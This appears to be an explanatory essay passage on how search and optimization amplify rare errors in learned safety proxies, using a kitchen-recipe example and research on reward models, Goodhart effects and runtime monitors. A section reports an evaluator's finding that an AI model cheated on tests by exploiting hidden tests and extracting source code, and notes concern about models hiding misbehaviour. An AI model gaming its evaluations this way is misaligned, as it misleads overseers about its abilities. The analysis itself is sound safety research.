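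Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested methods from several research communities on the same task. They measured the error rate among the inputs each method lets through, averaged over all possible thresholds. The results below are for one network design on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Test images | Average error rate with confidence | Average error rate with Mahalanobis distance |
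|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted, for example by blur or noise | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| With new classes from a similar collection | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| With new classes from a more varied collection | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| With house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance did better than confidence on two of the three tests with new classes but worse on everything else, including the ordinary images. With this network, it also did worse on the ordinary test images of all five other datasets. No method in the study beat simple confidence scores across the whole range of realistic failures. That doesn't make confidence a solution for the beans, because a classifier can be sure of a wrong answer.

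More recent work supports the distinction. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods designed to find novel inputs generally do less well at finding failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticizes researchers for still mostly evaluating the two abilities separately, although a deployed system needs both.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied systems that find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They recommend using a monitor for novel images alongside separate monitors for unsuitable operating conditions and for signs that the model itself is failing. They also warn that inputs which trigger faults left over from development are very hard to identify, especially when they are within the intended operating conditions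 and the training distribution.

### A scheme that trusts typical prompts

Some current proposals rely heavily on typicality. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting language models by learning what harmless prompts look like and flagging everything else. The method starts with about 40,000 harmless prompts and uses three text encoders, each of which turns every prompt into a list of numbers. For each encoder, it takes four measurements of where a new prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours, such as whether the prompt falls inside a small ball around one of the harmless prompts. A model fitted to those measurements for harmless prompts then gives the novelty score.

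In one reported test of offensive language, at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful examples, the system wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, so the system may partly have been detecting differences in style between them.

The scheme assumes that attacks "must deviate from the statistical regularities" of ordinary language. This is plausible for insults and for many prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It is much less plausible for the bean example, where the request for a slow-cooker recipe and the reply that leaves out a line are both ordinary. The paper's theorems don't resolve this, because they concern averages over a whole distribution of prompts. They would be better suited to testing a long run of decisions than to judging a single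 prompt.

### When asking about unfamiliar inputs is enough

Under the local-generalization assumption of Plaut and colleagues, the familiarity of an input does limit how dangerous a mistake on it can be, because copying the mentor's action from another input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. Suppose serving recipe x would add a risk h, so the mentor would throw it away, and let x′ be any recipe that the mentor would serve. The assumption then gives

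$$h \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert x - x' \rVert \ge \frac{h}{L}.$$

A seriously dangerous recipe must therefore be at least h/L away from every recipe that the mentor would serve. This rules out small pockets of serious error surrounded by safe inputs. In the unit square, each point in the wrong strip is within 0.00001 of a point that the mentor would approve. If L is 1, wrongly approving a point in the strip adds a risk of at most 0.00001. L would have to be at least 100,000 for the strip to contain a point where approval was certain to cause a catastrophe.

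An alarm based on distance then limits the risk. If the agent asks before serving any recipe that is more than a distance r from every recipe the mentor has served, each recipe it serves without asking adds a risk of at most Lr, even when the proxy is wrong about that recipe.

But small risks can add up over many decisions. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other adds a small risk, which is highest at the section's midpoint and falls to zero at its edges. An agent that knows the safe action in one section can't infer the safe action in the next. With 10,000 sections and L equal to 1, no decision adds more than a 1 in 20,000 risk. The mentor would be certain to get through a million rounds without a catastrophe, but an agent that has asked about only 100 sections and guesses in the rest has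 a chance of about four in a million.

This is why their guarantee also requires a learnable mentor policy. Learning from the mentor's answers keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the distance test limits the risk each one adds. Together they reduce the total added risk, not just the average per round.

The assumption is hard to do without. Plaut and colleagues also considered a world in which any departure from the mentor's action causes a catastrophe, however similar the inputs. An agent that rarely asks the mentor for help cannot be safe there, even if the mentor's policy is learnable.

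The size of L depends on how the system represents its inputs, as the missing line in the bean recipe showed. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an existing novelty score could supply the distances. But if that score used features like those of the network that confused dogs with cats, two inputs that need different treatment could have identical features, and then no finite L would work. Recording how long the beans had boiled would work better, because the danger would change gradually with boiling time. But the engineers would have to think of including it.

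## How does search turn a rare error into a likely choice?

The detector passes the bean recipe, but that matters little if the planner picks it only once in 100,000 dinners. According to the argument, a search will pick it much more often. This is easiest to check with *best-of-n*, a search in which the planner draws n candidates from D, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The number n measures *selection pressure*, or how strongly the search favours high scores over a random draw.

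Suppose every input in B outscores every input outside it. The planner then chooses from B whenever at least one of its candidates is in B. All n candidates miss B with probability (1 − ε)^n, so

$$\Pr(\text{choice in } B) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε = 0.00001, this gives:

| Candidates compared (n) | Chance of choosing from B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
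| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

The same formula gave the chance that a set of labelled recipes contains the beans. So if a planner compares as many recipes as the classifier learned from, it is as likely to come across the error as the training data was to include an example of it.

A novelty detector hardly changes these figures. Suppose it flags 1% of ordinary recipes and 1% of bean recipes, and a person reviews the planner's final choice whenever the detector flags it. With 100,000 candidates, the planner then serves the beans without review 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% without the detector.

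### What the table assumes

The table assumes the worst case for scores. If the score is unrelated to membership of B, the winner is no more likely to be in B than any other candidate, so the chance stays at ε for every n. If bean recipes score lower than everything else, the planner serves one only when all n candidates are bean recipes, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening with two candidates.

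To cover the cases in between, let ε(u) be the share of B among inputs from D that score u. Let f(u) be the density of scores under D and F(u) the fraction of inputs that score below u. A winner with score u could be any of the n candidates, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so

$$\Pr(\text{choice in } B)=\int \varepsilon(u)\; n\,F(u)^{n-1} f(u)\,du.$$

Everything after ε(u) in the integral is the density of the winning score. As n grows, that density concentrates near the top of the range, and the chance of choosing from B comes to depend only on ε(u) at high scores. The average of ε(u) over all inputs is ε, so a search amplifies the error only if ε(u) is higher at high scores than elsewhere.

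In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied the same integral for the average true quality of the winner. They wrote it in terms of ranks, because only the order of the scores determines who wins. With n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of candidates. They also proved that the curve for the winner's quality can't have more turns than the curve that relates quality to rank. For B, this means that if ε(u) rises throughout, the chance of a wrong choice never falls as n grows. If ε(u) rises to one peak and then falls, so does the chance of a wrong choice.

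Suppose one recipe in 10,000 is safe and even less work than the beans, such as cheese on toast. The planner then serves the beans only if it finds them and finds nothing like cheese on toast. The chance of this is 0.9% with 1,000 candidates and peaks at 3.5% with about 9,500. It falls to 0.003% with 100,000, because the planner almost always finds an easier safe dinner. Beyond the peak, a harder search is safer, but a planner that compares a few thousand recipes is still thousands of times more likely to serve the beans than a random draw.

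Testing with a small n reveals little about errors at a large n. If two scoring functions have the same ε(u) except among the top 0.001% of inputs, their chances of a wrong choice differ by at most 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n. With 100 candidates the difference is at most 0.1%, so a developer who tests best-of-100 could easily miss an error that makes most best-of-100,000 choices wrong.

### Lucky winners

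One reason to expect more errors at high scores is that winners are partly lucky. In decision analysis, people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are each worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the paper's simulated figures, but the shortfall still shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

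Write V for the true value of an option and X for the error, so that its score is U = V + X. If V and X are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X, the expected error in an option that scores u is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid U=u] = u\,\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_V^2}.$$

Let σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 0.5, so that a fifth of any score is error on average. The best of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of about 3.62, of which 0.72 is error and 2.90 is true value. Both grow as the planner searches more candidates. With a million, it overestimates its choice by about 1.09 on average, but the choice's expected true value rises to 4.35.

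Whether this makes ε(u) rise depends on what counts as an error. An overestimate of more than 1 occurs in 2.3% of random options and in about 27% of the winners of best-of-1,000. But half of all random options are worth less than average, compared with fewer than one in ten million of the winners. Overestimates matter to someone who has promised a particular result, but the bean recipe is a problem because it is bad, and this kind of luck makes bad choices less common.

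The usual remedy is to discount high estimates. *Hierarchical Bayesian analysis* does this by pulling each estimate toward the group's typical value. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar paper a year later. In the normal example, the right correction is to multiply every score by 0.8. This removes the disappointment but leaves the options in the same order, so the planner makes the same choice. Discounting changes the choice only if some scores need a larger discount than others, which requires knowing which scores are less reliable.

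### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are not so rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, or formally, if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

The normal distribution has a light tail. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy ones.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered a system that accepts any option with a score of at least t. They calculated how the average true value of the accepted options changes as t rises, assuming that errors are independent of true value. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to the average for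 unselected options. In that case, an extremely high score most likely belongs to an ordinary option with an enormous error.

Gui and colleagues found a similar pattern for best-of-n when true value has an upper limit. In a simple case, safe recipes have a true value of 1 and unsafe ones 0, and each recipe's score is its true value plus an independent error with density p. A safe recipe needs an error of u − 1 to score u, and an unsafe one needs an error of u. The odds that a recipe with score u is unsafe are therefore p(u)/p(u − 1) times the odds for a random recipe.

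| Distribution of errors | Multiplier on the odds of being unsafe, at a high score u | As u grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | e^(−(2u − 1)/(2σ²)) | Falls to 0 |
| Laplace, scale b | e^(−1/b) | Stays the same |
| Student's t (heavy-tailed) | Below 1 | Rises to 1 |

Even the heavy-tailed errors only make the score useless, so the highest scorers are no worse than a random draw. Suppose 1% of all the recipes people write are unsafe, and the classifier rejects nearly all of these, so its wrong approvals make up only 0.001% of recipes. With independent heavy-tailed errors, about 1% of the very highest scorers would be unsafe. That is a thousand times ε, but a planner that picked recipes at random without the classifier would serve unsafe dinners just as often.

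Search can do worse than a random draw only if the errors depend on the true value. Independence also matters for the reassuring half of the theory. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors, and the rest have no errors at all. The highest scores then nearly all come from the middling options, so the average true value no longer grows without limit. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because the better of the middling options need slightly less luck to reach a high score.)

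Gui and colleagues proved that if the errors are normally distributed but their spread varies with true value, the winner's average true value approaches whichever value has the widest errors as n grows. If the worst options have the widest errors, a large enough search ends up choosing them. In one of their simulations of this case, the winner's quality rose at first and then fell below that of a random choice.

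Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached a similar conclusion about questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right and wrong answers be normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If the wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, best-of-n improves at first and eventually gets worse. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at roughly

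$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000.

That estimate applies to wrong answers that are fairly common. An error as rare as the beans needs a wider spread of scores or a much longer search. Suppose the bean recipes score one standard deviation below the safe ones on average but vary twice as much. Best-of-1,000 then picks them about 0.02% of the time, and best-of-1,000,000 picks them about 1.8% of the time, which is 1,800 times ε, even though bean recipes typically score worse than safe ones.

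### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models (models that score a language model's answers), one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences that a chat model had written. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on the chat model's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers concluded that the rewards were probably light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors were too. They thought the errors were probably not independent of true quality, which could explain why other researchers had seen quality fall under strong optimisation despite the apparently light tails.

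These were small models even in 2024, but later measurements partly agree. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used open reward models still often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompt they were built for. The tails became heavier when the researchers trained a language model, with the ordinary KL penalty described below, to find token sequences that a newer reward model overrated. The shape of the tail therefore depends on what produces the candidates as well as on the reward model.

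Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that the tails differed greatly between prompts. But their scores had a fixed maximum, and they called a tail heavy when many responses scored close to it. Their results therefore don't show whether the errors were heavy-tailed in the sense that Kwa and colleagues used.

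Measuring how errors relate to scores is more useful for the argument about search. Yano and colleagues used reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Right answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This pattern eventually makes a longer search harmful.

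Gui and colleagues came closer to measuring ε(u) itself. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the eighth of responses that the model scored highest were right at least as often as average. In the other six, all of which involved programming, they were right less often. With one reward model, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was right 17 percentage points less often than a random one.

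This is good evidence that high scores usually go with fewer errors, and that in some areas they go with more. But it can't rule out an error like the beans. With 32 responses to a prompt, the top eighth is only four responses, and an error that occurs in one response in 100,000 would almost never be among them.

### Shortcuts that save work

In the kitchen example, the classifier only approves or rejects recipes, and the planner ranks the approved ones by cost and effort. Yudkowsky's Arbital article on conservative concepts describes this arrangement, in which the search looks for a "maximal-under-some-criterion instance" within everything the concept allows. Even if the classifier's scores had well-behaved tails, it would make no difference, because the planner doesn't rank recipes by those scores.

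A safety rule often excludes things that people would find convenient. If nobody gained by skipping the boiling, there would be less need to insist on it. So when a proxy for such a rule wrongly approves an option, that option often avoids the trouble of following the rule, as the beans do.

A planner that compares every approved recipe and picks the easiest will choose one from B whenever any recipe in B takes less work than the easiest safe recipe. This is true however rare the recipes in B are, because one such recipe is enough, and adding recipes to the approved set can never increase the work required by the easiest one.

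A planner that samples its candidates faces a smaller risk. Suppose the scores of safe recipes follow a bell curve, with u measured in standard deviations above the average, and skipping the boiling raises a recipe's score by 1.5 standard deviations. As long as the beans remain a small minority at that score,

$$\varepsilon(u)\approx\varepsilon\,e^{1.5u-1.125}.$$

Bean recipes are about a third as common at the average score as they are overall, but 130 times as common at four standard deviations above the average. The next table compares this case with the others.

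| Candidates compared (n) | Beans always win | Beans gain 1.5 standard deviations | Beans score lower but vary twice as much | Score unrelated to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.26% | 0.38% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.52% | 1.8% | 0.001% |

A moderate saving thus makes the error hundreds of times more likely, but still unlikely. Results come close to the first column only if the saving is large compared with the ordinary differences between recipes, or if the planner is comparing recipes that are otherwise nearly the same. The second condition is often easy to meet. If a family has asked for slow-cooked kidney beans, the candidates are much more alike, and skipping the boiling may be the largest saving available.

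Kwa and colleagues mention a broader version of this, in which true value and error compete for the same limited resources, so a system can raise its score by shifting resources from value to error. They describe a toy system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large an error it exploits. Once most of its reward comes from exploitation, it loses little reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

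But some wrong approvals make a plan more expensive, as with the imported mushrooms, so a search won't necessarily find a gap in the classifier. That depends on what the planner would gain by using it.

### How much search can amplify an error

Whatever the scores, best-of-n can choose from B only if one of its candidates is in B, and the chance of that is at most nε. The 3/m rule therefore extends to searches: after a clean test on m examples, the chance that best-of-n picks an error is below about 3n/m, again with 95% confidence, provided that the candidates come from the same distribution as the test. With 100,000 test recipes, this ceiling is 0.3% for best-of-100 and 3% for best-of-1,000. Keeping the same ceiling with ten times as many candidates takes ten times as many test recipes.

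The same reasoning works for other kinds of search. Let π be the distribution of the system's choices. If no input is more than M times as likely under π as under D, then

$$\pi(B)=\sum_{x\in B} D(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{D(x)}\;\le\; M\varepsilon.$$

For best-of-n, M is at most n. If an agent always takes the single best option, M is 1/D(x), where x is the option it takes. When x is one exact wording of a recipe, 1/D(x) is so large that the bound is uninformative.

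Researchers often use an average over the system's choices instead of the largest ratio. Two common measures are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|D)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{D(x)}, \qquad \chi^2(\pi\|D)=\sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{D(x)}-1.$$

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the ratio π(x)/D(x) over the system's choices, measured in nats. *Chi-squared divergence* is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1. Both are zero when π and D are the same.

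The smallest change that moves every decision into B, by either measure, keeps the inputs in B in their original proportions and multiplies all their probabilities by 1/ε, so the ratio is 1/ε for everything the system chooses. The KL divergence is then ln(1/ε), about 11.5 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 1/ε − 1, or 99,999. Zhang and colleagues derived the same logarithmic formula for the KL divergence of a system that moves all its choices to the highest-scoring outputs. The table gives the smallest possible divergences when only some decisions move into B.

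| Share of decisions moved into B | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 25,000 |
| 100% | 11.5 | 100,000 |

Making the beans a thousand times more common adds only 0.06 nats of KL divergence, because the logarithm of a thousandfold increase is about 6.9 and is weighted by the 1% of decisions affected. A chi-squared divergence below 1 guarantees that the system chooses from B at most about 0.3% of the time, while a KL divergence below 1 nat would allow about 12%. Hsu and colleagues used a more general form of the chi-squared guarantee, in which the proxy's average error on the system's choices is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the original distribution.

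For best-of-n, a formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n and a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With 100,000 candidates, these bounds are about 10.5 nats and 50,000.

The difference between the two measures matters because developers commonly penalize KL divergence when they tune language models, to keep the tuned model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail badly when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. For any target proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

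Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this to one in 10,000 adds more than 100 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.003 nats. The policy otherwise behaves almost exactly like the original model, so if true utility has a light tail, its average barely changes. With a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. If true utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, relaxing the KL penalty raises average utility without limit.

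Kwa and colleagues pointed out that the exploiting policies are only one family of high-reward policies, and that training may not find them. Their favourable results also concern averages, so a policy could improve the average dinner while making the unboiled beans a thousand times more common. The KL divergence would be 0.06 nats whatever the shape of the tails.

One of their experiments helps show how little KL divergence an ordinary-looking error requires. They searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate, and the best one scored about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for an average response. But the chat model's probability of writing it was about e^(−1,340). Using that sequence for just 1% of responses would require 13.4 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Serving unboiled beans at every meal would require 11.5 nats. If the request already specifies slow-cooked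 kidney beans, and one such recipe in 200 omits the boiling, always omitting it would require ln 200, or about 5.3 nats.

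## Would a real agent search in this way?

Few real systems work exactly like best-of-n, and some hardly search at all. How much a system amplifies a rare error depends on where its search happens and what takes the place of n.

### Three kinds of system

For a planner, n is roughly the number of options it compares before each decision. That number can be tiny, as when a person chooses between three ways to spend an afternoon, or enormous. If a plan has 20 steps with ten possible actions at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A planner that found the highest-scoring plan would find an error if one scored highest, however rare such errors were.

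Practical planners look at only a small part of such a space. In one common design, one network suggests actions, another predicts their results and a third rates those results, and the planner concentrates on the branches that have rated well so far. This guided search can reach an error in far fewer steps than random draws, as the search on the spheres did. The number of options then understates the selection pressure. A better measure is M, the largest ratio between how often the system chooses an input and how often D produces it.

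A policy trained by reinforcement learning may give a single answer without comparing anything, because the search happened during training. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the probability of every output x by e^(ηr(x)), where r(x) is its reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the policy starts out as D, then after T updates

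$$\pi_T(x) \propto D(x)\,e^{\eta T r(x)}.$$

Suppose all bean recipes earn the same reward and all safe ones earn slightly less, so that each update raises the odds of beans by 1%. Beans become 100 times as common after about 460 updates and reach even odds after about 1,160. This multiplier is comparable to n in best-of-n. While beans are still rare, multiplying their odds by 100 makes them about as likely as best-of-100 would if it picked beans whenever they appeared among the samples. Training to convergence with a KL penalty of strength β gives the same formula, with 1/β in place of ηT.

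Real training learns only from outputs the policy produces. A policy that still writes recipes as people do has a 63% chance of making the kidney bean error at least once in its first 100,000 attempts. It could also learn the error indirectly. If training rewards it for leaving steps out of thousands of other recipes, it may leave out the boiling the first time someone asks for kidney beans.

A model that only imitates people's recipes and samples one has an n of 1. It serves the beans about as often as people write them, give or take its errors of imitation. A request can bring some selection back, though. If E is the set of recipes that fit the request, then

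$$\Pr(B \mid E) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Pr(E)}.$$

Even if the model imitates perfectly, asking for a dinner so easy that only one recipe in 1,000 qualifies could raise the chance of beans to as much as 1%.

Developers often combine these methods. If training has made the beans 100 times as common, and the system then draws 100 answers and keeps the easiest, it serves beans up to 9.5% of the time. Neither stage looks like a very strong search, but together they match best-of-10,000 from the original distribution.

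### An adversary without malice

Suppose a search looks at n random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner comes from the upper end 51% of the time, because the top of the range is slightly further away. With 1,000 numbers this rises to 93%, and with a million it is practically certain. If the reference point moves to 0.501, the winner comes from the lower end with the same probabilities. A change of 0.002 in the goal therefore hardly affects a weak search but sends a strong one to the opposite end of the range.

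Under a strong search, a small error in a learned proxy can matter as much as if an adversary had looked for it. So some researchers want the learned goals of powerful systems to be *adversarially robust*, meaning that they should keep working even when something is searching for inputs that break them.

Others argue that if part of a system is trying to defeat its safeguards, the designers have already made a serious mistake and should fix that rather than strengthen the safeguards. The usual answer is that an ordinary planner puts pressure on the safeguards even if no part of it is trying to defeat them. It looks for the plans with the highest ratings, so if some bad plans get very high ratings by mistake, it is looking for those too.

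A more careful version of the doubt is about which plans an agent would think of. Suppose training has taught an agent to acquire diamonds, but its concept of a diamond includes a cheap imitation it has never seen. Studying geology has helped it find diamonds before, but looking for errors in its own concept never has, so it has no particular reason to look for the imitation.

This seems right for errors that an agent could reach only by setting out to find them, but the recipe planner can reach its classifier's error about the beans just by looking for steps to leave out. Looking for such steps is part of its job and may have worked well on many other recipes.

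*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers what this means for whole training schemes. Most proposals for making a system safe use helper models to train or check the main one. The essay rates the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. These ratings are FAR.AI's judgements, not measurements.

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
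|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people's examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, strengthened by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| A helper used only for auditing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning and plain imitation get the same rating for ability, so the difference in risk comes entirely from incentive. An adversary doesn't have to be cunning to have this incentive, since it "might be a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", the routine that adjusts a network's weights during training.

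Even an auditing tool can come under some optimization pressure if developers use its results to decide which training runs to abandon or which settings to change. They are then selecting for systems that pass the audit, much as researchers can overfit to a test set. Imitation avoids most of the problem, but according to the FAR.AI essay it reaches only about human performance, so developers who want more have a reason to add search.

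### An agent that cares about the dinner

Other critics agree that maximising a score is dangerous and conclude that designers should stop building systems that do it. In these systems, one part searches for plans that another part, the grader, will rate highly. The two parts work against each other because the search can succeed by fooling the grader, and the critics doubt that any grader could withstand a capable search. They propose an agent that cares about the outcome itself and uses its evaluations only as a guide.

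One automated cook might want only an easy recipe that the classifier approves. Another might want the family to have an easy dinner without falling ill, and treat the classifier's approval as evidence that a recipe is safe. The second cook can consider what would happen if it served a particular recipe, and also if it always chose recipes in a particular way. It could then foresee that a very wide search might pick a recipe the classifier had approved by mistake.

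The kitchen figures show how this would work. Suppose the work that recipes take follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the family would do 100 hours of extra work to avoid one case of poisoning. In the worst case, where the beans win whenever they come up, the cook faces these trade-offs:

| Recipes compared | Average work saved (minutes) | Expected loss from beans (minutes) | Net benefit (minutes) |
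|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 0.6 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 77 | 571 | −494 |

The second cook does best by stopping after a little over 100 recipes. To do this, it only needs to know roughly how often the classifier wrongly approves something, not that beans are the problem. A test on 100,000 recipes that finds no errors limits that rate to about three in 100,000, and a cook that took this as the error rate would stop at about 45 recipes. This strengthens the objection, because the agent can be careful without knowing where its evaluation fails.

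But it does need a sound estimate of how often it fails. If the cook underestimates the error rate by a factor of 100, it will compare about 8,000 recipes and serve the beans about 8% of the time. Labellers who share a false belief about slow cookers could cause this mistake, and a test that found no errors in 30 million recipes they had labelled would only make the cook more confident.

It is also unclear how to train the second cook. Some people care about the results of their work and not just about praise for it, so such minds are possible. Supporters of the objection suggest rewarding an agent when it achieves the intended result, and hope it will come to care about what those occasions had in common. They point out that rewards change how an agent thinks but needn't become what it wants.

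Even so, training on rewards is itself a search. An agent's good sense can restrain the searches it runs, but not the training that produced it. If thousands of updates rewarded leaving out the boiling, the agent may sincerely regard that as good cooking. The objection is about what a trained agent wants and sets aside how developers grade the agent during training, so it has little bearing on errors that enter a policy through that grading.

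An agent that cares about the right thing can still make bad choices. A child who really wants to work harder might read about brain surgery and ask a friend to try it. Supporters of the objection accept this and claim only that an agent that isn't looking for its own errors will run into fewer of them. That is plausible, but it's hard to say how many fewer. People search rather modestly and still fall for scams and destructive cults, although other people often design these to attract them.

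Some critics reply that any agent able to do difficult things must choose plans that a random draw would almost never produce, however it arrives at them. The upper limit on the chance of an error, Mε, depends only on what the system chooses, so good motives don't lower it. But good motives can keep the actual chance well below that limit if they lead the agent to prefer options that are actually better, rather than ones that only seem better because of an error in its evaluation.

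### Agents that exploit their tests

Some current agents don't behave like the second cook. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. METR defined cheating as trying to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

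METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because some of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

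Here the proxy was a passing score, and the intended concept was solving the task within the rules. A trained agent found many cases where it could pass without doing so, and these changed the result by a factor of more than 20. This is good evidence that such agents exploit scorers in practice, but it doesn't show that the exploited inputs looked ordinary. A submission with code for uncovering hidden tests would probably look suspicious to anyone who read it, and the figures cover only the cheating that METR detected.

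The results also don't show whether the model acquired this habit in training or worked out each exploit during the task. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions because of that review.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less openly, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Typical-looking errors raise a similar concern, because training can still reward exploits that look normal if developers penalise only the ones that look wrong to them.

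### When mistakes can be corrected

A search that exploits errors may do little harm if people can correct each error soon after it appears. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may do badly for a while when something new comes up, but retraining then corrects it.

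To make this precise, let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as intended from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of y can make at any step, and let k be the number of steps before new data can affect the system's decisions. Over T decisions, the goal is to fall short of a system that always behaves as intended by no more than

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T}).$$

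The average shortfall per decision then shrinks toward zero as T grows. But the worst possible total loss is about ρT, so the bound is informative only when T is well above k². If a recipe service handles 1,000 dinners in the time it takes to retrain, k² is a million dinners. After 100 million dinners, the bound is a tenth of the worst possible loss, ignoring the constant hidden in the O notation. Such a bound can be proved for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

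Search even has an advantage here, because it exposes errors sooner. A service that cooks 1,000 dinners a day would serve the beans about once in 100 days if it chose recipes at random. If search raises the rate to 1%, it will serve them about ten times a day. If someone traces the illness to the beans by the end of the first day and retraining takes another week, the service will serve about 80 dangerous dinners before retraining corrects the error. The planner may then exploit another error, which people would have to find and correct in the same way.

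This works only if the new labels are right. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making a system pursue it reliably, so his argument assumes that the objective is good. If everyone believes that slow cookers make beans safe, they may blame the illness on the salad and label the beans "safe" again. For some decisions, the evidence that would show which label is right doesn't arrive for years.

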